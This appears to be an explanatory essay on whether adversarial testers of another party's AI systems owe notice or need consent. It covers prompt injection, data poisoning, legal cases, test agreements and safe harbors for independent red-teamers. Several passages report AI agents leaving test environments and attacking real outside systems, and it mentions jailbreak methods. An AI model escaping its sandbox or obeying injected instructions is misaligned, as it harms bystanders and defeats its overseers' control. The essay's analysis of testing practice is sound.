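# Notice and Consent Before Adversarial Testing of Another Party's AI Systems

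## What it means to test someone else's AI system, and what notice and consent add

Adversarial testing means attacking a system to find out how it fails. AI companies do this to their own models before release, and they usually call it red-teaming, a term from computer security. Often, though, the tester is not the system's owner, meaning the party that controls the system and can authorize a test of it. Security firms attack other companies' systems under contract, academics attack commercial chatbots, and governments have reasons to look for weaknesses in a rival's software. Recently, AI agents have also strayed out of one company's test into another company's servers.

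People disagree about what a tester owes the owner before a test. Some say the tester owes only notice, which means telling the owner that the test will happen without asking permission. Others say the tester needs consent, which is the owner's permission, given before the test and limited to a stated scope (these servers, this week, read but don't delete). A tester who needs consent can't go ahead if the owner refuses or doesn't reply, but one who only has to give notice can.

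Probing is a broader term than testing. It covers any deliberate attempt to learn a system's weaknesses from outside, whatever the motive, so a thief and a safety researcher may both be probing the same chatbot.

### How people attack AI systems

The easiest attacks to mount go through a model's inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes evasion, in which an attacker alters an image or a data record so slightly that it looks much the same to a person but the model gets it wrong. A model can mistake an altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign, for example. The counterpart for chatbots is prompt injection, in which the attacker writes text that makes the model ignore its developer's instructions, or hides such text in a web page that the model will read later. Neither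 attack requires knowing how the developer built the model. Such "black-box" attacks work through interfaces "readily available for normal use", so a student with an ordinary account can run one.

Other attacks happen earlier, through the training data. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes some of the examples the model learns from. In the backdoor version, the bad examples contain a particular pattern, and the model misbehaves when that pattern appears after release. Poisoning somebody else's system is more serious than typing odd questions into it, because the damage lasts until somebody finds it and repairs the model.

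An AI system also includes the servers, passwords, staff accounts and network around the model. In their taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on this platform to traditional cybersecurity, which had customs for testing other people's systems before chatbots existed. Much of the practical experience with notice comes from that field. Attacks through the model's inputs can also do harm. The same taxonomy includes energy-latency attacks, in which someone who can only send queries uses them to degrade a service that other people rely on.

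### Why a test looks like an attack

The owner learns something from a test only if the tester does roughly what an attacker would do. So the tester sends the same crafted inputs, scans and fake emails, and often tries as hard to hide them. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes testers slowing down their scans to avoid being noticed by security staff. The tester differs from the attacker in purpose and permission, but neither is visible in the traffic, and the person monitoring it may never have seen the contract or email that gives permission.

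In August 2018, two technology companies alerted the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, to a live imitation of the login page for its national voter database, according to *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018). The DNC and its database contractor thought the page was a nearly finished attempt to steal passwords. The hosting company suspended the account behind it, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement. The account turned out to belong to a contractor working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which wanted to test security.

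Bob Lord, the DNC's security chief, said the test "mimicked several attributes of actual attacks", according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. That is more or less what a good test should do. The Michigan party said it had approved the exercise, but the DNC controls the database and grants state parties access to portions of it, so the approval came from a user of the system, not its owner. Lord told Barrow that he wanted to encourage such drills, as long as testers notify others who might mistake them for real attacks. By his account, a phone call to the DNC would probably have made the call to law enforcement unnecessary. The target was an ordinary database, but the same points about notice and consent apply to AI systems.

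### Four kinds of tester

A hired tester has the owner's consent from the start, but someone must still decide who else inside the organization should know. NIST distinguishes overt tests, which the IT staff know about and agree to, from covert tests, which only upper management knows about and has permitted. A covert test is a no-notice test because the defenders on duty don't know about it. The few insiders who do know are called the control team. When the defenders see something alarming, somebody has to check with an agreed contact whether it belongs to the test or to a real attack, which is called deconfliction. Some organizations appoint a trusted third party to do this, so that nobody launches a full response to a test.

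Hired testers also need such a contact for their own findings. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a test that the agency ran at the request of a critical-infrastructure organization. The testers failed to get in with fake emails, but then found a web shell, a small script that gives remote control of a server. It was left over from an earlier program for reporting vulnerabilities, apparently by someone testing in good faith. The testers used it to get in and immediately told the organization's trusted agents.

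A law can also authorize testing without the owner's consent. CISA, for example, may look for weaknesses in US federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies".

An outsider who tests a product on the market has neither a contract nor a statute. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, write about this person: the independent researcher who attacks a released model and may or may not have the company's explicit consent. Leading companies' terms of service forbid testing for most sensitive flaws, they point out, and companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. They want AI developers to offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban testers who follow stated rules. (A company can promise not to sue or ban. Only a government can promise not to prosecute.)

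Longpre and colleagues also report that researchers have very different ideas about whether and when to tell a company before they publish. Disclosure means telling the affected party, after a test, what the tester did or found, and a researcher can do this without having given notice beforehand. The report rests on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it covers only the testers' side. Still, if testers disagree this much, a company can hardly rely on being told before they publish.

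When a state probes a rival's AI systems, the owner hasn't consented and would refuse if asked. Such probing risks escalation, a rise in the scale or seriousness of a conflict, intended or not. Diplomats have long used confidence-building measures to reduce this risk. These are steps that make a state's conduct easier for rivals to understand, such as announcing a military exercise. Puscas (2022) writes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the term entered diplomacy at the Helsinki conference of 1975. The early European measures had 35 states notify each other of military activities and observe them. Such measures are voluntary, and Puscas lists deception and selective compliance among their common problems.

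It is an open question whether anything similar could cover attacks on a rival's AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, summarizes a white paper by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts. The experts want tests of military AI to include attacks on its datasets and models, but their recommendations concern how a state tests systems it develops or fields itself.

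Finally, a test can reach a bystander, a person or organization that nobody meant to target. This can easily happen across connected networks. In a 2023 test of a federal agency, CISA found that the agency's network had trust relationships with outside partners, and CISA's team used one of them to enter another organization's network. The team was looking for such paths, so the partner was not fully a bystander. A clearer case came in July 2026, when the model-hosting company Hugging Face reported an intrusion to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had taken part (Fortune, 2026).

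### From no duty to consent

The possible rules run from asking nothing of the tester to asking for the owner's permission.

| Rule | What it costs the tester | What it gives the tested party |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing, apart from the risk of getting caught | Nothing, unless the tester chooses to share |
| Disclosure afterwards | The work of writing up the findings, and exposure to a lawsuit or a ban | A chance to fix the flaw and make sense of old logs, but no help during the test |
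| Notice to a few insiders | Reliance on a control team that may leak or call a halt | A quick way to tell the test from a real attack, and a fair measure of how the defenders react |
| Notice to the owner | Surprise, since the owner may patch, block or simply watch harder that day | Time to make backups, warn staff and put someone by the phone |
| Consent | Delay, negotiated limits and the chance of a refusal | Control over what the tester touches, when, and how far it goes |

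The rules can combine. In a no-notice test, the owner consents and a handful of people below the owner are notified. More openness doesn't always serve the tested party better. NIST finds overt testing cheaper, less risky and more common. Covert testing is slow and misses many vulnerabilities, but it shows everyday security better because the administrators aren't on their guard.

*CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (eWeek, 2026) describes two recent CISA tests that show the kind of thing owners hope to learn. Defenders at a water organization cut off three compromised workstations after about ten, two and 20 minutes. Defenders at a government-services organization also received alerts but did not respond effectively. Such results reflect an ordinary day only if the staff weren't expecting the testers. The water organization's quick response shut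 the testers out, so its IT staff ran the testers' program on a chosen machine to let the exercise continue. With this help, the test could no longer measure how fast the staff would catch an intruder, but it could still show what an intruder could reach. The testers went on to take over the domain, the system of accounts and permissions that governs the network.

Most of these rules can be easier to follow when both parties have agreed on a standing line of contact, with named people at each end, for announcing tests or explaining incidents. Without one, a tester who wants to give notice has to guess whom to write to, and the recipient has to guess whether the message is genuine.

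### A power-grid operator at two in the morning

Suppose a power-grid operator uses an AI system to detect intrusions. It gives each network connection a suspicion score and alerts the night shift when a score passes a threshold. At 2 a.m. someone starts sending connection attempts to the gateway that engineers use for remote maintenance. Each attempt differs a little from the last, and the scores keep falling as the sender learns what the system won't flag. The log would look the same with or without notice of a test, whoever sent the traffic. At most, notice would give the night shift someone to ask whether the traffic is part of a test.

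Suppose the sender is a hired firm. The shift supervisor calls the security director, who belongs to the control team and has the firm's schedule and source addresses. If these match the activity, the director can let the shift keep responding and step in only if it is about to disconnect a substation. If they don't match, the operator may have a real intruder who arrived during the test by coincidence or knew about it. Telling the whole shift in advance would have spared everyone the scare, but the operator would have learned very little about how its staff respond at 2 a.m.

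The tester could instead be a university laboratory that has studied the detector, a commercial product, and wants to know whether its results hold on a live network. The operator would see a university's address, but that is weak reassurance because intruders also work from machines they have taken over. If the laboratory sent an email the day before with its addresses, the hours of the test and a phone number the operator could verify, the staff on shift could check that the traffic was the laboratory's. The operator could also block the laboratory, which would then learn nothing about the detector. Notice wouldn't settle the harder question of whether the laboratory should be attacking a live grid at all. The detector's manufacturer can't settle that either, because the operator controls this installation and the operator's customers could lose power. The laboratory could avoid most of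 the problem by buying a copy of the detector and attacking that.

A rival state's cyber command would probably route its attempts through rented servers in a third country, so the operator would see traffic from those servers and call its government. Officials would then have to decide whether someone is only studying the detector or also preparing a blackout, which would involve the same work. A message from the rival might calm things, much as some states notify each other of missile launches, but it would also point the operator to the weakness the rival had hoped to learn about. The government might not believe the message either, since a state planning sabotage would have good reason to send the same one.

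The last sender is an AI agent that another company had set to defeat a practice detector inside a closed network. The agent found a way out and attacked the operator's detector. The staff on shift may see more attempts per minute, coming from a cloud provider's address, but otherwise the same pattern. Nobody could have given the operator notice, because nobody planned to test its detector. An agreed channel might still help, but only if the testing company notices that its agent has got out. The company could then disclose the incident while it is still happening, by calling the operator and saying which addresses to block, and shut the agent down.

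Supporters of requiring the owner's consent argue that the owner knows best what a test might break and has to deal with any damage. Supporters of independent testing reply that an owner who can refuse a test can hide a flaw from the people who rely on the product. Those who favor surprise tests argue that only a few insiders should know about them, because defenders behave differently when warned. Some want states to announce tests to each other so that a rival doesn't mistake a probe for the start of an attack. Others favor probing rivals in secret, arguing that knowledge of a weakness is useful only while the rival doesn't know to fix it.

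## The case for requiring the owner's consent

Under the strictest rule, nobody probes a system without its owner's written permission. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their computers, already work this way. In Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?*, one tester explains that their firm always gets written permission stating which systems it may test, partly because entering someone's computer without permission can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit in many countries. The tester thinks companies that let AI agents do this work should have to know the limits too.

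An outsider usually can't tell what a test will break. A power-grid operator may know that its maintenance gateway crashes under a fast scan, or that last week's backup failed, but a tester can't see either fact from the internet. If the gateway crashes, the operator has to repair it and explain the outage to its customers. The tester normally loses much less. It seems wrong for the party that knows less and loses less to decide alone whether to run the test.

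The problem grows with the number of testers. Suppose twenty laboratories each decide for themselves whether it is safe to attack the operator's detector. If nineteen hold back and one goes ahead, the detector is still attacked. A commentary in SC Media predicts that more organizations will test AI systems, citing researchers at this year's Black Hat security conference who reported that attacking AI agents now costs a fraction of what it used to. Under a consent rule, the operator can refuse all twenty laboratories or schedule their tests so that they don't interfere with one another.

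A rule based on good intentions would also be easy to abuse. A thief who gets caught can claim to be a researcher, and nobody can inspect his motives, whereas anybody can phone the owner and ask about a permission. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the British government is worried that a broad legal defense for researchers would give criminals cover. (The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have looser laws and haven't reported any difficulty prosecuting criminals.)

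### What goes into a test agreement

SC Media lists what security teams normally settle before a test, and most of it also applies to AI. The grid operator might, for instance, hire a firm to attack its detector.

The agreement would list the network addresses of the targets, in this case the detector and the maintenance gateway, and name the accounts the testers may use. For an AI system, it should also specify the model version and whether the usual safety filters are on, because a model can behave very differently without them.

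The exclusions are the systems the testers must leave alone even if they find a way in. Here they would include the controls that open and close circuits at substations, and any network that belongs to a supplier. Testers need the exclusions in writing because they are good at following unexpected paths.

The agreed dates set when the permission begins and ends, and can specify hours if the operator wants its best engineers available during the test. They also give the testers a deadline for removing anything they have installed. The web shell that CISA's testers found on their client's server was apparently left over from an earlier test, and a criminal could have used it too.

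Stop conditions are events that end the test without discussion. The firm might agree to halt if the detector takes more than two seconds to score a connection, if a real intruder appears, or if the testers find customer records. To handle these events, each side names a specific person as its emergency contact, rather than a general help desk. That person will answer the phone at any hour and has the authority to stop the test or restart a server.

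By the end of a test, the testers hold passwords, screenshots and a record of the operator's weaknesses, all of which a real attacker could use. The agreement therefore specifies what they may copy, who may see it and when they must destroy it. Transcripts of conversations with a model need the same care, since the model may have repeated private information.

Even an agreement that gets all of this right can fail if the test doesn't take place where both sides think it does. SC Media describes an evaluation that OpenAI ran with an outside company, Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but it could reach the internet. The target's made-up name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. The commentary recommends two further clauses for AI tests. One would require the evaluator to keep a dated record of the exact setup of every run, including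 its network access. The other would require the evaluator, if it later discovers a fault in a setup, to tell every customer whose runs used that setup, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test.

### What computer-crime law forbids

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to get information from a computer by deliberately accessing it without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. The Congressional Research Service explains that this applies to any computer connected to the internet. Running the same commands can therefore be legal or a federal crime, depending on whether the owner agreed.

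In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the second half of that prohibition. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had permission to use a law-enforcement database for police work, but he looked up a license plate in it for private gain. The Court ruled for him 6–3. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, it held that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the majority calling this test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren was allowed to access the records, so looking one up for an improper reason did not exceed his authorized access.

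The ruling doesn't help a tester who gets past a login screen without permission. What else counts as a gate is less clear. An analysis in Lawfare finds a suggestion in the opinion that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password. The Court declined to decide whether a written rule in a contract can also close a gate, and this matters a great deal to anyone who tests a chatbot against its terms of service. (US prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith researchers, but it doesn't stop a company from suing.)

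British law is stricter. According to Mondaq's *Computer Misuse And Hacking Offences*, a person commits the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 by making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so someone who only triggers a security procedure can be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Katharina Sommer of the security company NCC Group told Raywood (2019), in *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*, that researchers who don't have the owner's permission are breaking the law. She objected that this also protects criminals, because researchers won't ask a gang for permission to examine its servers.

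In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged a statutory defense for researchers, and the King's Speech of May 2026 announced changes to the 1990 act. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop on finding a vulnerability, without checking whether it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, would qualify. They would have to do the work personally, and the plans don't address work done by an AI agent. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders now need to run automated tests at machine speed, which lawmakers never had in mind when they passed the act.

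Both laws predate chatbots, and it is unclear how far they cover prompts that make a model misbehave. Someone who gets a public chatbot to give instructions for a weapon has used an account the company provided and received text. On the gates reading, this person hasn't entered any closed area, unless the terms of service count as a gate. Getting a shop's support bot to hand over another customer's order history would be different, because that information was off-limits to the tester. It probably doesn't matter much that the tester used a prompt instead of a stolen password. Getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions falls somewhere between these two cases.

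A tester in Britain seems to be at greater legal risk. Every prompt makes the company's computer perform a function, and a failed attempt to reach data counts, so much depends on whether the tester intended to reach data without authorization and knew the access was unauthorized. Terms that forbid the test would help a prosecutor argue both intent and knowledge. Attacks that slow or damage a service raise separate offenses in both countries, whatever the access restrictions. Supporters of the consent rule therefore can't claim that the law already forbids every uninvited prompt, but they can say that written permission saves the tester from having to guess whether a test is legal.

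### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

Written permission helps only if it comes from someone who has the authority to give it. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test its buildings and computers. Shortly after midnight on September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were in the Dallas County Courthouse when the alarm went off. According to De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County (2026), they had found a door unlocked, closed it, and then bypassed the lock to document the weakness. They waited for the police. They write that six officers checked their identities and authorization and told them they were free to go.

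Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them jailed. A court employee phoned him to ask for their release, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), and the chief justice of Iowa came the next day to apologize to the sheriff. The two men nevertheless faced burglary charges and $100,000 bail, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). The county later reduced the charges to trespass, and prosecutors dropped them on January 30, 2020.

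The dispute was over who could authorize the test. Dark Reading's *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped* points out that the state courts used the building, but the county owned and operated it. The sheriff's office provided its security, several county offices there had nothing to do with the courts, and nobody had told the county about a test. According to the Associated Press (2019), an outside law firm that investigated for the courts concluded that the state seemed to have authority over security in its own areas, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers. It was unclear whether this authority extended to the rest of the courthouse. The investigators found no bad faith on either side and thought the biggest mistake was failing to consider the effect on the counties.

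The agreement was also poor. Coalfire had drafted it from 2015 documents, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it. It allowed lockpicking and required the courts' approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Court officials told the senators that they knew of no request for approval and hadn't expected anyone to enter at night. De Mercurio and Wynn say their client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The court administration had said in a statement a week after the arrests that firms like Coalfire use "the same techniques any attacker may use" (reprinted in Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt*, 2019). The outside investigators called the contract language ambiguous.

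The men sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the case ended on January 21, 2026, when the defendants agreed to pay $600,000 in return for a release and dismissal of the claims. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but no court decided whether the state could consent to a break-in at a county building.

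Supporters of strict consent can fairly cite this case. Polk County's sheriff, whose courthouse the testers also entered, told the senators that his deputies would normally answer an alarm by going inside and assuming a crime was under way. Someone could have been shot. The testers could have asked their client who owned each building and obtained a second signature from each county. According to Diaz, the plan was not to tell law enforcement about the test so that it would be realistic, but one informed county official could have kept that secret.

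### The Linux patches and the Menlo Report

Testers can wrong people without breaking into anything. Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, relies on maintainers to review patches, the small changes that contributors send in. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip a security flaw past the maintainers. Without the agreement of anyone on the Linux side, they used invented names to email patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce a vulnerability. They said that once a maintainer responded favorably, they pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct fix, so no vulnerability entered Linux through the experiment.

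The researchers argued that they were studying the review process, not the reviewers. They hadn't asked the university's ethics board before they started, but the board later accepted that the work wasn't research on human subjects. Many maintainers still felt that they had been the subjects. In April 2021 another member of the research group sent in patches of doubtful value. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected a second experiment and stopped accepting contributions from the entire university. Linux developers then had to recheck hundreds of the university's earlier patches, most of which were sound. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper.

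Other people lost time and trust because of the experiment, including colleagues at the university who had nothing to do with it. Asking permission wouldn't have ruined the experiment, because a few senior maintainers could have approved it without telling the reviewers.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, gives the ethical principle behind this criticism. It adapts the rules for research on human subjects to research on computers and networks. Under its principle of respect for persons, participation in research should be voluntary and based on informed consent, and researchers should also consider people who aren't the target but are affected. An ethics board can waive consent, for instance when asking people is impracticable and the risk to them is small, but researchers can't make that decision themselves.

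The maintainers were entitled to decide whether to spend an evening on somebody's experiment, even if no flaw ever reached a user. That is a reason to ask for consent even when a test does no damage. The argument is weaker for tests of a chatbot, where often only software handles the messages, though it regains some force if the company's security staff spend the night investigating.

### Whose consent counts

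The confusion in Iowa involved two governments, but an AI product can easily involve four parties. With a hospital's chatbot for booking appointments, for example, one company developed the model, another rents out the servers, the hospital wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the calendar, and patients type in their symptoms.

A sensible consent rule lets each party consent only for the part it controls. The hospital can let a tester try to make the chatbot cancel other people's appointments. It can't let the tester flood the rented servers with queries, since other customers' programs may run on them. It also can't waive the developer's rules on how people may use the model. A tester who wants to know whether the model itself will give dangerous medical advice to anyone who asks in the right way should ask the developer for consent.

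Patient consent is a harder problem, because a successful attack might expose someone's medical record. The hospital is responsible for that record and has a good reason to find out whether it leaks, but a patient who booked an appointment did not agree to let a security firm read it. Asking every patient isn't practical. The tester can avoid the problem by attacking a copy of the system filled with invented patients. If the test has to use the live system, the agreement can at least require the tester to stop at the first real record and tell the hospital.

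Asking each company for consent takes time, and any of them can block the test. The hospital can avoid some of this difficulty by negotiating testing rights when it buys the chatbot, since the vendor then has a sale to gain by agreeing. A tester who isn't sure whom to ask can start by working out who would have to repair each thing that might break.

### Government testing by agreement

Governments have mostly followed the consent rule when they test AI models before release. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to major new models before and after their release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a broader framework that the White House completed in the summer of 2026. An executive order of June 2 had called for the framework, and in August an official said that it was ready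 and that talks on the next steps were under way. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the government invites developers to take part but doesn't compel them.

Consent has a practical advantage. An outsider can't test an unreleased model, or a released one with its safety filters off. A developer that cooperates can provide both kinds of access and explain odd results. A government that demanded access might get the model without the developer's help.

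The developer can also decline, or agree but offer two days of access instead of two weeks. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for Britain's AI Security Institute, partly because of July's attack on Hugging Face. If Parliament gave the institute the power to demand access, a developer could no longer block it by refusing, much as US agencies can't keep CISA out of their systems by withholding permission.

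### Owners who refuse or narrow a test

The consent rule gives a veto to the party with the most to hide. An owner who suspects a flaw can refuse the test, exclude the flawed part, or allow too little time to find the flaw. Restricting the test in either of these ways may be worse than refusing it, because the owner can then advertise that the product passed an independent test.

The aftermath of the Iowa arrests shows that an owner can restrict testing for mixed reasons. The Associated Press reported that the chief justice banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers at the state's courthouses, and ordered court administrators to consult local officials about tests. This was understandable, since the night of the arrests could have ended in a shooting. But De Mercurio and Wynn say they had got into every building on their list, often by trivial means, and that nobody fixed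 the weaknesses they reported while politicians argued about the arrests. They sell such tests, so they have an interest in saying this. Even so, the ban on after-hours entry prevents testers from checking whether the doors are locked at night.

Supporters of the consent rule answer that a tester can ask to run a specific test and publish any refusal, so that customers can draw their own conclusions. This works better when the company has competitors than when it is, for example, the only electricity supplier in town. Supporters add that testers can state the limits of their work in the report, so that nobody mistakes three hours with one feature for an examination of the whole product.

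A better answer is to let someone other than the owner require the test. A regulator can make it a condition of a license, and a large customer can make it a condition of a purchase. The tester still needs authorization and works to an agreed scope, but the owner can't refuse without losing the license or the sale. This only works if a regulator or customer wants the results, and for many AI products there isn't one yet.

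An outsider can also buy a copy of a product that is for sale and attack it on their own equipment, as the university laboratory could do with the grid operator's detector. This also works for models that anyone can download, but not for the leading commercial chatbots, which run only on servers the developer controls or approves. An outsider has to test those chatbots through an ordinary account, which the developer can close. A few careful prompts from such an account are unlikely to crash anything or expose a stranger's records, so the owner's knowledge of what might break matters much less there than on a live power grid.

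## The case for independent testing without permission

Consumer groups buy kettles and child seats from ordinary shops, test them until they fail and publish the results. Few people think the groups should ask the manufacturers first. Supporters of independent testing want similar treatment for AI products that millions of people use. A tester acting in good faith would have to disclose the findings to the developer afterwards but wouldn't need its consent beforehand.

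A chatbot's flaws mostly harm its users, who can't do much to check it themselves. A parent won't try four hundred ways of asking about self-harm before letting a teenager use it. The developer may well have tried them, but it has a product to sell and decides which results to publish.

A ban on testing also tends to deter honest researchers more than malicious users. A university researcher who needs the account for other work cares about the terms of service, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon doesn't. Longpre and colleagues worry that honest researchers will therefore avoid testing the weaknesses that malicious users exploit.

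Outsiders have found many flaws by testing released products. Longpre and colleagues list attacks that work because the prompt is in a language that is rare in the training data, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customization service without the developer noticing. A company might have found these flaws itself, but its users would then have depended on the company to tell them.

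The argument is much weaker when a test can hurt other users, for example by flooding a shared service or poisoning training data. Testers can often avoid this harm with a little care. To find out whether a shop's support bot leaks order histories, a tester can open two accounts, buy something with each, and try to get the bot to show one account the other's orders. If the attack works, it exposes only the tester's own data.

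### Seven developers' rules in 2024

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues compared the rules for seven AI systems: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2, the image generator Midjourney, and models from Inflection and Cohere. They recorded how much access each company gave researchers, whether it paid for reports of security holes, whether it promised not to sue, and what happened to users it suspected of breaking its rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced those rules. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at the other four companies.

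"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that people lost accounts over public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had reported that Midjourney's images plagiarized existing ones. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

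There is less evidence of legal threats. Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual-property lawsuit. But the researchers companies had pursued under hacking law mostly worked in ordinary computer security. The closest AI example is OpenAI's claim, while defending a copyright suit, that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT when it investigated the model.

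Fear of a ban can still change what people study. In the informal discussions behind the paper, researchers described choosing milder attacks, delaying their work and sharing results only with close contacts. Much of the research concentrated on Llama, partly because researchers could download and test it without risking an account. The discussions didn't include anyone the rules had deterred completely, so they may well understate the problem.

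OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and some promised not to sue people who reported them. These promises covered traditional security problems, such as getting into somebody else's account. A researcher who got a model to produce hate speech generally had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which weakened their promises. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety.

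### What the safe harbors would promise

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith.

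This promise wouldn't help a researcher whose account the company has closed. The second proposal, a technical safe harbor, would commit the company to reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts that researchers use for such work, and to reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. The company could also let universities or nonprofits decide who counts as a researcher. Each organization would get its own access keys, so the company could trace queries to it, and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. A company that didn't want to share this decision could instead offer appeals with published criteria, preferably with an independent reviewer.

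The university route still requires a kind of permission, because somebody has to approve the researcher before testing starts. A university has less reason than the developer to fear an embarrassing result, but a researcher with no institution might find it no easier to persuade.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company's rules cover, avoid disrupting the service and leave other people's data alone. If they came across such data, they would have to stop, report the flaw and delete their copies. A company could abuse these conditions by writing a very narrow list of permitted systems. Longpre and colleagues try to prevent this by asking that the safe harbor cover every kind of output the usage policy forbids.

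Developers may object that anyone who wants a recipe for nerve gas can claim to be testing the filters. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what the person does. It would cover someone who reports the flaw promptly and keeps the dangerous details confidential, but someone who sells the recipe could still be sued.

This answer works better for lawsuits than for account bans, since a court can look at the whole story afterwards. A developer that sees a stranger make sixty attempts to get a nerve-gas recipe has to decide within minutes whether to cut off the account, before there is any report to judge. Registering researchers through universities helps with this, and it seems reasonable to require registration for the few subjects where one successful answer could kill people. Requiring it for a study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in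 English would mostly waste everyone's time.

A company's promise also can't protect researchers from prosecution, and some countries prohibit making a model generate certain content, particularly images, whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for this work.

### Disclosure when a flaw is hard to fix

Security researchers use coordinated disclosure to warn a company about a flaw without alerting criminals at the same time. The researcher reports the flaw privately and waits for an agreed period, usually 90 days, before publishing. The company can use this time to fix the flaw, and it has a reason to hurry because publication will follow anyway.

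The routine fits AI models less well. An engineer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, but there may be no line to change when a model gives dangerous answers to requests phrased as poems. The developer can train the model against the known poems, but a slightly different poem may still work. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer can't recall the old version. After 90 days the researcher may therefore be publishing an attack that still works.

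Researchers can usually publish a finding without publishing the full attack. They can describe the type of request, how often it worked and on which models, and give the exact prompts only to the developer and a few colleagues who want to check the result. This makes the work harder to reproduce, and a determined reader may still reconstruct the attack from the description. But if the finding isn't published, users will go on trusting a safeguard that doesn't work, and some attackers will probably find the same flaw on their own.

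An attack that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed. In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group made three proposals for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, so that companies could reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Companies would run reporting programs that accept a broad range of flaws, including those outside traditional security, and protect the people who report them. Shared channels would carry each report to everyone the flaw affects, possibly including several developers and the businesses that build on their models.

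Without shared disclosure arrangements, a researcher who breaks five developers' chatbots has to find a contact at each developer and agree on a publication date with each one. Shared arrangements reduce this work, but they also mean that more people learn of the attack before anyone has fixed it, and any of those people could leak it.

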